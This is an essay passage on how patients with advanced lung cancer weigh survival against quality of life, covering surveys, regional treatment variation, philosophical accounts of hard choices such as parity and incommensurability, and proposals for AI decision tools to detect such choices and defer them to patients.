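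For *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer* (1998), Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch interviewed 81 patients who had already had chemotherapy. The interviewer described a woman with the same disease who would live about four months without treatment, and asked whether the patient, in her place, would accept chemotherapy if it added one week of life. If the patient said no, the interviewer offered one month, then three, and so on up to 24 months.

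When the side effects were severe, with a possible hospital stay and a 1% chance of death, five patients would have accepted chemotherapy for one extra week of life. A few would have refused it even for 24 extra months (the paper gives their number as six in one place and nine in another). The median patient wanted nine extra months to accept it, or four and a half if the side effects were mild. One patient who would have accepted it for a week reasoned that somebody might discover a cure in that time. A woman who would have refused it even for two years said she had lived a full and productive life and did not want anything to spoil the time she had left.

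These answers imply very different values of *q*, the worth of a month on chemotherapy relative to a month without it. A patient who needs *T* extra months to break even values 4 + *T* months on chemotherapy the same as 4 months without it, so *q* = 4 / (4 + *T*). For the median patient facing severe side effects, this gives 4/13, or about 0.31. Accepting chemotherapy for one extra week of life implies a *q* of about 0.95 or more, and refusing it for 24 extra months implies a *q* below 0.14. The docetaxel decision depended on whether *q* was above 0.66, which is well inside this range.

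Taken literally, the lowest figure means seven months on chemotherapy are worth less than one month without it, even though the side effects described in the interview lasted only a few days after each cycle. The woman who refused two years probably didn't decide by adding up months.

Patients also differ about which harms they would risk a shorter life to avoid. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981), in *Speech and survival*, studied cancer of the larynx, where surgery can offer a better chance of survival but removes the voice box. About 20% of their volunteers would have chosen radiation instead, to keep their voices. Wise, Fried and colleagues, in *Speech and Survival*, reasonably objected that none of the volunteers had the disease. *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life* later reported that 20% of actual patients would have given up some life expectancy to keep their voice or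 their earlier quality of life. Of the health professionals in that study, 46% thought their patients would make that trade. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them very reluctant to risk dying during surgery. Radiotherapy fitted the values of several of these patients better than surgery, even though surgery may offer a better chance of being alive in five years.

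The proportions in such studies depend a good deal on who answers and when. Only 22% of Silvestri's patients chose chemotherapy with an average survival of seven months over supportive care with an average of four, but they had already finished their treatment. *Palliative chemotherapy or best supportive care* (2003) covered 140 patients who still had the decision ahead of them, and 68% favoured chemotherapy. The two groups had different cancers and different prospects, so the figures don't contradict each other. In both studies, a substantial minority disagreed with the majority.

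### Care that does not match the patient's goal

Care is goal-discordant when it aims at something other than what the patient most wants, for example when a patient who wants comfort gets treatment designed to prolong life. Silvestri's results look like widespread goal-discordant care. All 81 patients had received chemotherapy, yet fewer than a quarter would have chosen it for three extra months of life, the best estimate of its benefit at the time.

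Not all of that gap is evidence of a mistake. Most patients (68%) would have taken chemotherapy to relieve their symptoms even if it added no time, so some may have had it for a reason they still endorsed. Others may have changed their minds after experiencing it. But only about a quarter remembered anyone discussing supportive care as an option when they were first diagnosed. Memory is unreliable, and Silvestri and colleagues did not interview patients when they made the original decision. Still, if even half of those who remembered no such discussion were right, a large share of the group was never told that supportive care was an option.

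Other patients know that they have a choice but misunderstand what they are choosing. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, surveyed 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread when it was diagnosed. In such cases chemotherapy may add weeks or months of life and ease symptoms, but it does not cure the disease. When asked how likely they had thought a cure was, 69% of the patients with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer gave an answer other than "not at all likely".

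Those percentages are easy to overstate because they include people who answered "a little likely" or "don't know", and the few who refused to answer. Some patients may also have understood the prognosis but not wanted to say so to a stranger on the telephone. Later research still suggests that many patients misjudge their chance of a cure. In *Clinicians' and Advanced Cancer Patients' Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity*, which followed 986 patients between 2020 and 2023, 74% were wrong about whether treatment could cure them. *Expectations concerning cancer treatment* (2024) compared patients who had advanced, inoperable lung cancer with their oncologists. About three-quarters of the patients put the chance of a cure above 50%, while at most about a fifth of the oncologists did.

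A mistake about the chance of cure matters more than most because it can reverse the decision. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier studies in which patients with advanced cancer would accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of cure but would refuse the same treatment for a substantial increase in life expectancy with no chance of cure. A patient with those priorities who wrongly believes that chemotherapy offers a 1% chance of cure will choose it, and anyone looking at the records will think the patient values longer life above comfort.

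Asking patients whether they are happy with their doctor won't reveal whether they are mistaken about cure. In the 2012 survey, patients who gave their doctors the highest marks for communication were more likely to be mistaken than those who gave the lowest. The 2020–2023 study found that patients with more optimistic expectations were more satisfied with their care. Perhaps doctors who leave room for hope get better ratings, but neither study recorded what the doctors said.

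Patients can also be wrong about what they give up by choosing comfort. Many people think of palliative care as what happens after a patient stops trying to live longer. In *Early Palliative Care for Patients with Metastatic Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer*, Temel, Greer and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 151 newly diagnosed patients at Massachusetts General Hospital to standard cancer care, either alone or combined with at least monthly meetings with a palliative care team.

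After 12 weeks, the patients who saw the palliative team had a better quality of life than the others, scoring 98.0 against 91.5 on a scale that runs to 136, and fewer had symptoms of depression (16% against 38%). Among the patients who died during the study, 33% of the palliative group had received aggressive care at the end, against 54% of the others. Aggressive care meant chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life, or hospice care that came very late or not at all. The palliative group also lived longer, with a median survival of 11.6 months against 8.9.

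The extra survival is the least certain of these results. Land (2011) pointed out that the trial was small and not designed to measure survival. The trial also doesn't show that palliative care works better than chemotherapy, because both groups had similar cancer treatment. But it found no sign that palliative care shortens life. A patient who declines palliative care in order to live longer is therefore making a factual mistake, and their choice should not be counted as evidence of how much they value time.

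### Why some regions treat more than others

Researchers usually study what drives treatment across a country by comparing regions. The United States is convenient for this because Medicare, the public insurance programme for people over 65, covers nearly all older Americans on similar terms. Wennberg, Brownlee and colleagues (2008) found that Medicare spending per person varied 2.5-fold between regions after adjusting for local prices and for the age, race and health of the population. The local supply of beds, specialists and angiography units (which X-ray the heart's arteries) accounted for half of the regional variation in hospital stays for medical conditions, visits to specialists and angiography.

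Wennberg and colleagues explain the variation by arguing that doctors who lack guidance assume that more care is better and use whatever capacity they have. They found little correlation between regions' spending and the prevalence of severe chronic illness, so high-spending regions don't seem to have more hospital beds simply because people there are sicker. People in some regions may still want more treatment, and testing that requires asking them.

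*Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (Cutler, Skinner and colleagues, 2019) uses surveys of both patients and doctors. Its main analysis draws on answers from 1,516 patients and 985 doctors in 74 regions, which contain about half of the Medicare population. The patients said whether they would want tests or specialist visits that their doctor thought unnecessary, whether they would want a ventilator to gain a week or a month of life, and whether they would take drugs that eased their suffering but might shorten their life. The doctors said how they would treat patients described on paper.

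One of these patients was a 75-year-old man with the most severe grade of heart failure. He was already on the best available drugs and had perhaps an even chance of dying within a year. Guidelines advised against giving such a patient an implantable defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart back into rhythm, and Medicare would not pay for one. Yet 62% of cardiologists would have recommended one at least most of the time. Only 29% would have discussed palliative care that often, although the guidelines called for it.

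Cutler and colleagues labelled doctors "cowboys" if they consistently recommended intensive treatment beyond the guidelines, and "comforters" if they consistently raised palliative care. About a quarter of doctors were cowboys and 37% were comforters. Spending in the last two years of life was about 12% higher in regions where the share of cowboys was 15 percentage points higher, and 5.7% lower where the share of comforters was 18 points higher. How often doctors brought patients back for routine visits also strongly predicted spending.

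| Measures used to predict a region's end-of-life spending | Share of regional variation explained |
|---|---|
| Cowboys and comforters | 36% |
| Cowboys, comforters and frequency of follow-up visits | 62% |
| Patients' preferences alone | 20% |
| All the doctor and patient measures together | 66% |

Once the doctors' answers are in the model, the patients' answers explain only four more percentage points of the variation. Money and fear of lawsuits explained little of the difference between doctors. The cowboys did not seem to be more skilled, either. In a separate analysis of 560,392 heart attack patients, people in regions with more cowboys were no more likely to survive the year. Cutler and colleagues estimate that end-of-life spending in these regions would fall by 35% if there were no cowboys, every doctor were a comforter and all of them followed the guidelines on follow-up visits.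 They call this estimate conjectural, and it rests on correlations.

The study probably understates the role of patients. It relied on hypothetical questions answered by about 20 patients per region, and Cutler and colleagues accept that it may have measured preferences less accurately than doctors' beliefs. They also cite a 2016 study in which Amy Finkelstein and colleagues followed Medicare patients who moved between regions and attributed roughly half of the regional difference in spending to the patients themselves. That half includes the patients' health as well as their wishes, so it does not measure how much their values matter.

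A more basic limitation is that the 20% figure comes from comparing regions, so it doesn't estimate how often individual patients get the care they would choose. Suppose half the people in every region want aggressive treatment, half want comfort, and every doctor gives each patient what they want. Patients' values would then explain all the variation within each region and none of the variation between regions. Cutler and colleagues mention earlier work that matched survey answers to the same people's medical claims and found a strong link between what individuals wanted and how much care they sought. Values do seem to affect the care a patient gets, but they are a poor explanation of why dying patients receive so much more treatment in Miami than in Minneapolis.

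### When is variation legitimate?

Variation in treatment can be appropriate, so a health service needs a way to tell which differences to leave alone. According to an article in Health Voices, the Agency for Clinical Innovation, a public body in New South Wales, considers a difference in care unwarranted if it is not a proportionate response to the evidence or to patients' needs and "informed choices". Reviewers look at whether the care fits the evidence, whether the clinicians had the skills and resources to provide it, and whose needs and expectations drove the decision. The agency accepts differences that come from tailoring care to the patient, but not those that reflect the clinician's preferences or financial interests.

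For choices that depend on values, the evidence above supports a somewhat stricter test. A difference between two patients' treatment is legitimate when each choice is informed, the choice is the chooser's own, and the chooser will bear its consequences. All three conditions are needed because each rules out cases that the other two would allow.

| Choice | Informed? | The chooser's own? | Chooser bears the outcome? |
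|---|---|---|---|
| A patient who knows what chemotherapy offers refuses it to keep her last months undisturbed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A patient accepts chemotherapy because he believes it may cure him | No | Yes | Yes |
| A patient who understands the options gives in to relatives who insist on treatment | Yes | No | Yes |
| A well-informed doctor who prizes longer life steers every patient towards treatment | Yes | Yes | No |

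The third condition is that the values behind a treatment choice are the patient's. A doctor who knows the evidence thoroughly and acts on sincere convictions meets the first two conditions, but much of the variation between cowboys and comforters is still not legitimate, because the patient has to live with the result. The same condition explains why a surrogate, who decides for a patient who lacks capacity, should follow the patient's values rather than the surrogate's own.

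None of the conditions is all or nothing. Nobody outside the specialty is fully informed, so the first condition can require only that the patient has made no mistake that would change the decision. Believing in a cure is often such a mistake, but misremembering the drug's name is not. A choice can also be the patient's own even if other people influenced it. Silvestri and colleagues mention that patients may fear alienating their families or hope to live until a child's wedding. A father who accepts chemotherapy because his daughter's wishes matter to him has made his own choice. If he accepts it only to stop her from arguing, he probably hasn't, but an outsider may struggle to tell the difference.

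### Doctors' habits as unwritten rules

These findings also support an argument for formalising treatment choices. Without a written rule, the decision often depends on the doctor's habits rather than the patient's wishes, and those habits work like a rule that nobody has written down or checked. Two patients with the same disease and the same wishes can then get different treatment because they live in different towns. Under a protocol, they would at least get the same treatment, and critics could read the protocol and object to it.

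This argument is right for some decisions, such as whether to use a defibrillator, where the risks outweigh the benefits for nearly every patient in that condition and a firm rule would have prevented a good deal of harm. The argument is much weaker where informed patients disagree. *Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) explains why, using the idea of a preference misdiagnosis.

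Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn argue that the right treatment depends on two diagnoses, one of the disease and one of what the patient would choose if fully informed. They call a mistake in the second a preference misdiagnosis. They illustrate it with two women who both have needless breast surgery. Linda, aged 58, never had cancer, and the hospital investigates as soon as it discovers the error. Susan, aged 78, has cancer and heart failure, and her surgeon insists on a mastectomy. She learns only afterwards that a friend of the same age took hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else first. Susan would have done the same had she known, but the hospital does not investigate because nobody there knows that anything went wrong.

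Doctors seem to misjudge what their patients want. Mulley and colleagues cite a study in which doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. In a Canadian study, specialists identified people who were medically suitable for a joint replacement, and only 8 to 15% of them wanted one after a standard conversation about the options.

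Better information also changes what patients choose. In one trial, the share of back-pain patients with a slipped disc who chose surgery fell from 47% to 32% once they were well informed, while among those with spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, it rose from 29% to 39%. That fits the evidence, since slipped discs tend to get better without surgery and stenosis does not. The results are not all so tidy. An American study found that 40% fewer men wanted prostate surgery after learning about the risk to their sex lives, but a small British trial pointed the other way. (Mulley earns royalties from decision aids, though the report discloses this and mentions the British result.)

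Replacing doctors' habits with a single rule would remove the variation between regions without necessarily reducing the number of patients who get a treatment they would not have chosen. Mulley and colleagues write that standardisation pushes the variation "from the regional level to the individual level". Suppose two regions each have 100 women with early breast cancer, of whom 60 would choose to have only the tumour removed and 40 would choose a mastectomy. Surgeons remove only the tumour in 90 cases in the first region and 30 in the second, so at least 30 women in each get an operation they would not have chosen. A national rule that every woman should have only the tumour removed would end this threefold difference, but 80 women would get the wrong operation, compared with at least 60 before.

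A rule can do better than surgeons' habits when informed patients nearly agree, which is also when GRADE permits a strong recommendation. If 90 women in each region would choose to have only the tumour removed, for example, 20 women in total would get the wrong operation under the rule, compared with at least 60 under the surgeons' habits.

Where patients are divided, Mulley and colleagues propose to formalise how decisions are checked rather than how they are made. A health service would take a random sample of patients who had decided on a treatment but not yet started it, teach them about the options with a decision aid, test their understanding and ask whether they had changed their minds. It could then publish the proportion who had as its rate of preference misdiagnosis. The procedure is the same for every patient but leaves the answer to them. It measures the first condition of the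 test fairly directly and would catch some failures of the second, since patients who had merely deferred to the surgeon would have a chance to say so.

The measure would be imperfect, because the wording of a decision aid can sway people, and no one knows how high the rate would be. Mulley and colleagues believe that preference misdiagnosis causes much of the variation between regions, but they infer this by arguing that other causes are too small, and they accept that no one can yet calculate its share. They also admit that few clinics use decision aids, partly because doctors are busy and some patients don't want the responsibility. If a clinic neither informs its patients nor checks what they would have chosen, leaving a decision unformalised mostly protects the doctor's discretion.

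## Is one option always better for the patient?

A hospital can detect a preference misdiagnosis only if the patient has a preference once fully informed. Many of Silvestri's patients clearly had one. But a patient could learn everything about docetaxel and still be torn. Perhaps one option is better for her and she can't tell which, or perhaps neither is better.

### What would make one option better

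Philosophers disagree about what makes something good for a person. Their views leave four possibilities for the choice between docetaxel with palliative care and palliative care alone.

| Possibility | What it means for the choice | What a perfect algorithm could do |
|---|---|---|
| One option is better whatever the patient thinks | Some things are good for people regardless of their opinions, and one option provides more of them | Name the better option without asking her |
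| The patient's values make one option better | One option gives her more of what she cares about | Name the better option after learning her values |
| Several options are permissible | Neither choice would be a mistake | Remove the bad options and leave the rest |
| There is no complete ranking | Neither option is better, and they are not equally good | Remove the bad options and report that the rest have no order |

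Some of these can be true together. Two options may both be permissible because they are equally good or because there is no ranking between them. A ranking can also leave some pairs of options unranked, whether it comes from the patient's values or from facts that don't depend on her.

Relativism is a poor defence of leaving the choice open, though people sometimes appeal to it. It holds that claims about what is good are true only relative to the standards of a person or a culture. If relativism is right, the claim that doctors should respect patients' choices is also true only relative to some standard, and a doctor whose own standards put longer life above everything else would make no mistake by pushing every patient towards docetaxel.

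Crude subjectivism, the view that the best option for a patient is whatever she currently wants most, also gives less support to letting patients choose than it seems to. It implies that chemotherapy is best for a man who wants it because he wrongly believes it will cure him. Most subjectivists avoid this by counting only what a person would want if properly informed. Even then, the right answer is a fact about the patient's psychology, which somebody else might discover. If a questionnaire or an AI model could measure her wishes more accurately than she could, subjectivism about what is good for her would give no reason to let her choose. Subjectivism also misdescribes what a torn patient is doing, because she is usually trying to work out what is worth wanting, and examining her existing wishes may not tell her.

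A realist about value thinks that some things are good for people whatever anyone believes. This isn't necessarily a reason to let experts decide, because a realist can also be a pluralist, who thinks there are many such goods. More time with a daughter, a clear head and a month without nausea are all good. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), note that plausible accounts of well-being value both longer life and better quality of life. They conclude that anyone who cares about well-being must either accept that some trade-offs between the two can't be ranked or find a flaw in the argument that they can't. The next part of this section sets out that argument.

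Pluralism alone doesn't establish the gaps. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains, two options can offer different goods and still be easy to compare. Ten more healthy years are better than one afternoon without a headache. Options that are hard to compare overall may be easy to compare in one respect. For example, docetaxel and palliative care are easy to compare if the only question is which gives longer life.

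A realist can also accept that different treatments are best for different people. Whether a size 40 shoe fits depends on the person wearing it, but it is not a matter of opinion. Docetaxel may be better for a woman who hopes to meet a grandchild due in six months, and worse for one who wants to spend the spring in her garden. On this view, Mr Johnson, who would rather die than lose a gangrenous toe, may still be choosing badly, even if he is choosing what he most wants. This pluralist realism seems a better basis than crude subjectivism for leaving the lung cancer choice open, because it explains why either option can be reasonable without implying that every choice a patient could make is reasonable.

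### The extra week

Decision theory usually assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. The earlier calculations with *q*, the worth of a month on docetaxel relative to a month without it, all relied on this assumption. They compared 7.0 × *q* with 4.6, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

The small-improvement argument challenges completeness. Versions of it go back to the 1950s, and the philosopher Ruth Chang gave it its name. Take a patient who has heard all the evidence and finds neither docetaxel nor palliative care alone better. If they were equally good for her, her *q* would be exactly 4.6 / 7.0, or about 0.657. Now suppose docetaxel offered one more week, which would make 7.23 months. At the same *q* it would score 4.75 against 4.6, and she should take it. Even an extra hour should be enough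 to decide the matter. But a patient who is torn between more time and an easier time would probably still be torn after hearing about the extra week. The argument runs as follows:

1. Neither docetaxel nor palliative care alone is better for her.
2. Docetaxel with an extra week is better for her than docetaxel without it.
3. Docetaxel with an extra week is still not better for her than palliative care alone.
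4. If docetaxel and palliative care alone were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So they are not equally good, and since neither is better, completeness fails.

If a week seems too short to notice, the patient can imagine two or three. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues the same way about a slice of apple pie, adding cream and then cinnamon until it is definitely tastier than before but still not tastier than a lemon sorbet. One definite improvement that doesn't decide the choice is enough for the argument. Chang cites experimental work suggesting that people do make such judgments.

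A large enough improvement in survival on docetaxel would settle which option is better for the patient. Suppose she thinks that any *q* from 0.5 to 0.8 is a reasonable way to value her months on the drug. If docetaxel offered more than 9.2 months, it would be better than 4.6 months of palliative care at every *q* in her range, because 9.2 × 0.5 is 4.6. If it offered less than 5.75 months, it would be worse at every *q*, because 5.75 × 0.8 is also 4.6. Between those figures, the drug is better at some reasonable values of *q* and worse at others. Both 7.0 and 7.23 months lie well inside this gap, so the extra week makes no difference.

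The small-improvement argument is about a single patient who could reasonably weigh her own months either way. Disagreement between patients is a different problem. A woman who is sure that her *q* is 0.5 and a man who is sure that his is 0.8 will choose differently, but neither is undecided, and each may have a complete ranking of the options.

### Four explanations of being torn

The simplest explanation is that one option is better for the patient but she doesn't know which, so the first step of the argument is false. Patients are certainly ignorant of many things, including whether they will be among the one in ten whose tumours shrink. But Chang objects that people can be torn even when they have nothing left to find out. She imagines a patient who must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, where all that matters is which hurts more in the patient's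 own judgment. The patient may judge that neither hurts more and that they are not equally painful. Since her own judgment determines which hurts more for her, she can't be ignorant of the answer.

This works better for pains a person has already felt than for treatments she hasn't tried, because people may misjudge how chemotherapy will feel. But the torn patient could know in advance what every day of both futures would be like and still not know which to choose. A defender of the ignorance explanation would have to say that one future is better in a way that even this knowledge doesn't reveal. That may be true, but it wouldn't help her choose, and an algorithm couldn't discover it from any amount of clinical data.

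In a chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, John Broome argues that the problem is vagueness. Some colours are definitely redder than a given orange, others definitely aren't, and for those in between neither answer is definitely right. Similarly, "docetaxel is better for her" may be neither definitely true nor definitely false. If so, the small-improvement argument fails because its first and third steps are not definitely true. Vagueness is a simple explanation, since everybody already accepts that words like "bald" and "red" have borderline cases. It also explains why the choice changes by degrees, with more of the patient's reasonable values favouring docetaxel as its benefit rises from 5.75 to 9.2 months.

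Broome once had a stronger argument, based on what he called the collapsing principle. Under this principle, if A is definitely not better than B, but it is not definite that B isn't better than A, then B is definitely better. If the principle always held, two options could never be definitely unranked. Broome now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for his holidays but doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Applied to France and Ireland, the principle implies that France is definitely large, but applied to France and China, it implies that France definitely isn't. Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases.

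Chang's main objection to vagueness is that people can settle a borderline case by stipulation. If a clerk has to record whether a man is bald, the clerk can pick any reasonable cut-off without being wrong. A patient deciding how to spend her last months does not seem to be choosing a definition of "better". This is a serious objection, but a defender of vagueness could answer that people may care a great deal about how they resolve a borderline case when so much depends on it.

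Joseph Raz accepts the small-improvement argument and concludes that the options are incomparable. His example is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career would still not be better than the musical one. Chang objects that if two options cannot be compared, reason cannot guide the choice between them, and a patient could only choose arbitrarily. Yet patients do seem to reason about such choices, and they sometimes conclude that they have most reason to choose one option.

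Raz can reply that a choice is justified as long as the alternative isn't better, a standard that the economist Amartya Sen calls maximisation. Both docetaxel and palliative care alone would meet this standard. Chang thinks this reply confuses an option that was compared with the alternative and found no worse with one that is "not worse" only because no comparison was possible. She denies that the second kind of "not worse" can justify a choice.

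Chang's own explanation is that the options are on a par, meaning that they can be compared but neither is better and they are not equal. She says the difference in their value has a size but no direction. For example, two student essays can both deserve a B, one for its originality and the other for its careful argument, without being equally good or one being better. Unlike equality, parity does not always carry over from one pair of options to the next. Docetaxel may be on a par with palliative care alone, and palliative care alone on a par with docetaxel plus an extra week of life, but docetaxel with the extra week is better than docetaxel without it.

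To show that such options can be compared, Chang asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. She argues that a small change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this may be a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does.

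The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has a less mysterious account of parity, in which one option is better than another if reason requires people to prefer it, and two options are on a par if reason permits preferring either. This fits the patient who has a range of reasonable values for *q*. The case for parity therefore does not have to rest on the series of sculptors, but Rabinowicz still needs to explain which preferences reason permits.

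The existence of a gap is better supported than any one explanation of it. The explanations differ in what they recommend to a torn patient. If the problem is ignorance, she should look for more information where she can get it. Chang thinks a coin toss would be acceptable if the problem is vagueness or incomparability, but would miss something if the options are on a par, because the patient can then commit to one of them.

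On Chang's account, committing means putting oneself behind some feature of an option and so giving oneself a new reason to choose it. A patient might commit to being present when her grandchild is born. The birth already counted in favour of docetaxel, but her commitment makes it count for more. She can create reasons in this way only when the reasons she already has are on a par. She may instead drift, taking the drug because the clinic usually gives it, and Chang doesn't call that irrational. It is controversial whether a person can create a reason by committing, and a sceptic may say that the patient has only formed a preference.

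Commitment also helps answer a standard objection to gaps in a ranking. Suppose the patient chooses docetaxel when it offers 7.23 months, switches to palliative care alone, and then switches back when the drug offers only 7.0 months. Each switch was permissible, but she has lost a week for nothing. Real patients could do something like this by repeatedly changing their minds while the disease advances. Chang answers that a patient who has committed to one option has a reason to stay with it. Broome answers that she may change her mind, provided she disowns her earlier choice. A program that treated each appointment as a fresh choice and selected any permissible option would have neither safeguard.

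### Weighted sums and Pareto frontiers

Decision software often compares options using a weighted sum. A designer rates each option on several counts, such as length of life, comfort and independence, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. Every option gets a single number, so one option always comes out better or the two come out equal. A narrow margin depends on the designer's weights, and slightly different weights could reverse it, so it does not show that the choice is hard. Kangyu Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, makes this point about AI systems in general in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), a paper presented at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in 2026. Wang argues that a weighted sum presupposes completeness, meaning that one option must be better or the two must be equal, and so cannot represent a choice in which neither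 is true.

Designers can put off choosing weights by calculating a Pareto frontier. An option is on the frontier if no alternative is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Wang describes a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues that simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States. It compared them on total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and how sick the recipients were. The researchers could rule out any policy that was not on the frontier, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers. This is a sensible use of the method, because rejecting a policy that is worse in some respects and better in none requires no value judgment.

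The frontier does not show which of the remaining choices are hard. Docetaxel is on it because it offers more time, and palliative care alone because it offers more comfort. But a treatment that added one hour of life and caused three months of vomiting could also be on it, because patients would live longest with it, even though hardly anybody would find that choice difficult.

A frontier also can't show whether a choice is hard or a tie. Wang's example is a shopper choosing between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. The first has more apples and the second has more oranges, so both are on the frontier. Adding an apple to the first bundle will settle the choice if the shopper values the two equally, but it may not if the shopper is torn. The frontier is the same in both cases because it contains no information about how the shopper trades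 apples against oranges.

A model's uncertainty isn't a reliable sign of whether one option is better, either. If a program gives docetaxel and palliative care alone a 50% chance each of being the right recommendation, it may lack information, the options may be tied, or the choice may be hard. Wang points out that measures of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities cannot distinguish these cases.

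Language models don't usually add up scores for real options, and an advanced model asked about docetaxel can produce an answer that calls the choice hard and explains why. Wang accepts this but argues that the model is predicting what a decision-maker would say, not weighing the options itself. For a patient seeking advice, it may matter more whether the model correctly identifies which choices are hard. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models with people on moral choices about who should receive a kidney, and found that models tended to give a single recommendation even where people persistently disagreed. Training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, but they still didn't fully match people in when they were undecided. So a language model can learn something about hard choices, and Wang's argument is stronger against systems that optimise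 a score.

### Leaving hard choices to people

In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, Chang (2021) wants designers to change how machines handle values. She thinks current AI relies on three false assumptions: that values can be measured on a common scale, as weights can; that one of two options must be better unless they are equal; and that the values in a choice always exist beforehand and can be discovered. She thinks people sometimes create their values by choosing. If so, a system that learns only from past behaviour will miss values that a person hasn't yet settled on.

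In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices, stop, and wait for a person to decide. She expects machines to go on making easy choices for people. For the lung cancer patient, such a program would rule out treatments that are clearly worse, show how docetaxel and palliative care alone differ, and report that it cannot rank them. The patient would then decide, and the program could use her decision in later planning.

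On Chang's account, even an accurate prediction of the patient's commitment would not replace asking her. Her commitment gives her a new reason because she makes it, and a program that predicts it does not make it for her. This argument depends on Chang's disputed view that people can create reasons. Someone who rejects that view can still object to acting on a prediction, but needs a different argument, based on the patient's authority.

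Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, puts a challenge to Chang. If two options are on a par, choosing either is reasonable, so it's not clear what harm a machine does by picking one. Chang compares the machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. None of the choices need be bad, but the child ends up living the life the parents wanted. The comparison is persuasive for a series of large decisions, but less so for a patient who has one decision to make and would be relieved if someone else made it, although even she could choose to hand it over.

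Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* similarly argues that whether to delegate a decision depends on its structure and the values at stake, not on how important or personal it is. This fits the medical examples, since repairing a broken hip is important and personal but an easy choice for nearly everyone.

The technical work is at an early stage. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project led by Chang that uses simplified models and has a grant from the UK's research funding agency. In the part on recruitment, the system alerts the hiring committee when two candidates are on a par. The committee decides what matters most, and its answer changes how the system ranks later candidates. Another part is an app that uses language models to help people with personal choices. The recruitment design would need care in a hospital,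 because if one patient's commitment to living longer changed the ranking for the next patient, the system would impose the first patient's values on the second.

### Can a machine find hard choices, or resolve them?

Wang agrees with Chang that current AI systems do not handle hard choices properly, but criticises her argument. Chang doesn't say which kinds of AI she means or discuss the fact that language models can describe a choice as hard. Her theory is about responding to reasons, which Wang thinks no existing machine does. Wang also asks why machines need to recognise hard choices, given that people have long relied on ordinary software that cannot. Stopping to ask a person about a hard choice would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and could cause a crash.

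Wang says some decisions, including some in healthcare, may be too urgent for this. That is a fair objection in an emergency, but a weak one for a patient considering docetaxel, who usually has time to think. Wang recommends concentrating on systems that don't have to choose very often or very fast. He also disagrees with Chang about tossing a coin. She thinks haste might make a coin toss acceptable in a hard choice, but the way the options relate never does. Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but agrees that it is often unsuitable when the stakes are high.

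Wang divides the difficulty into two problems. The first, the identification problem, is that AI systems designed as optimisers cannot distinguish a hard choice from a tie or a clear preference. One result is that data about people's choices becomes an unreliable guide to their values. Suppose the records show that a patient took docetaxel. She may have preferred it all along, been torn and picked it arbitrarily, or been torn and then made up her mind. The entry is the same in each case, so a model trained on such records would learn a preference that some patients never had. Asking patients to mark a choice as hard would help only if they could distinguish being torn from being unsure or indifferent, and Wang doubts that most people could without training.

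He proposes an ensemble, a set of models that work on the same decision. Each model has slightly different weights, which represent one permissible way of trading the goods against each other. If all the models rank the same option first, the system does too. If they disagree, it reports a hard choice. The case of the patient whose reasonable values for *q* run from 0.5 to 0.8 shows how this would work with just two models.

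| Survival with docetaxel | Score at *q* = 0.5 | Score at *q* = 0.8 | Palliative care alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | Palliative care alone |
| 7 months | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.6 | Hard choice |
| 7.23 months | 3.6 | 5.8 | 4.6 | Hard choice |
| 10 months | 5.0 | 8.0 | 4.6 | Docetaxel |

The system passes the small-improvement test, since the extra week does not change its result. Wang offers the ensemble as a concept and has not tested whether it is practical. The main difficulty is choosing the weights, because someone must decide that 0.5 and 0.8 are permissible and 0.3 isn't, and a narrower range would make some hard choices look easy. If 0.5 and 0.8 came from two different patients, disagreement between the models would show that people differ, though each patient might find the choice easy. If they were the limits of a doctor's guess about one patient, the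 disagreement would show only that the doctor should ask her. Wang insists that being uncertain about the right weights is different from there being no single right set, but the arithmetic is the same in both cases, so a designer would have to record which one the range represents.

The resolution problem would remain even if a machine could identify every hard choice. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning new facts. People do this by reconsidering their aims and priorities. Some AI systems can revise their goals to a limited extent, but only within a framework that people designed for their own purposes. A program could pick at random or fall back on one set of weights, but Wang doesn't count either as resolving the choice.

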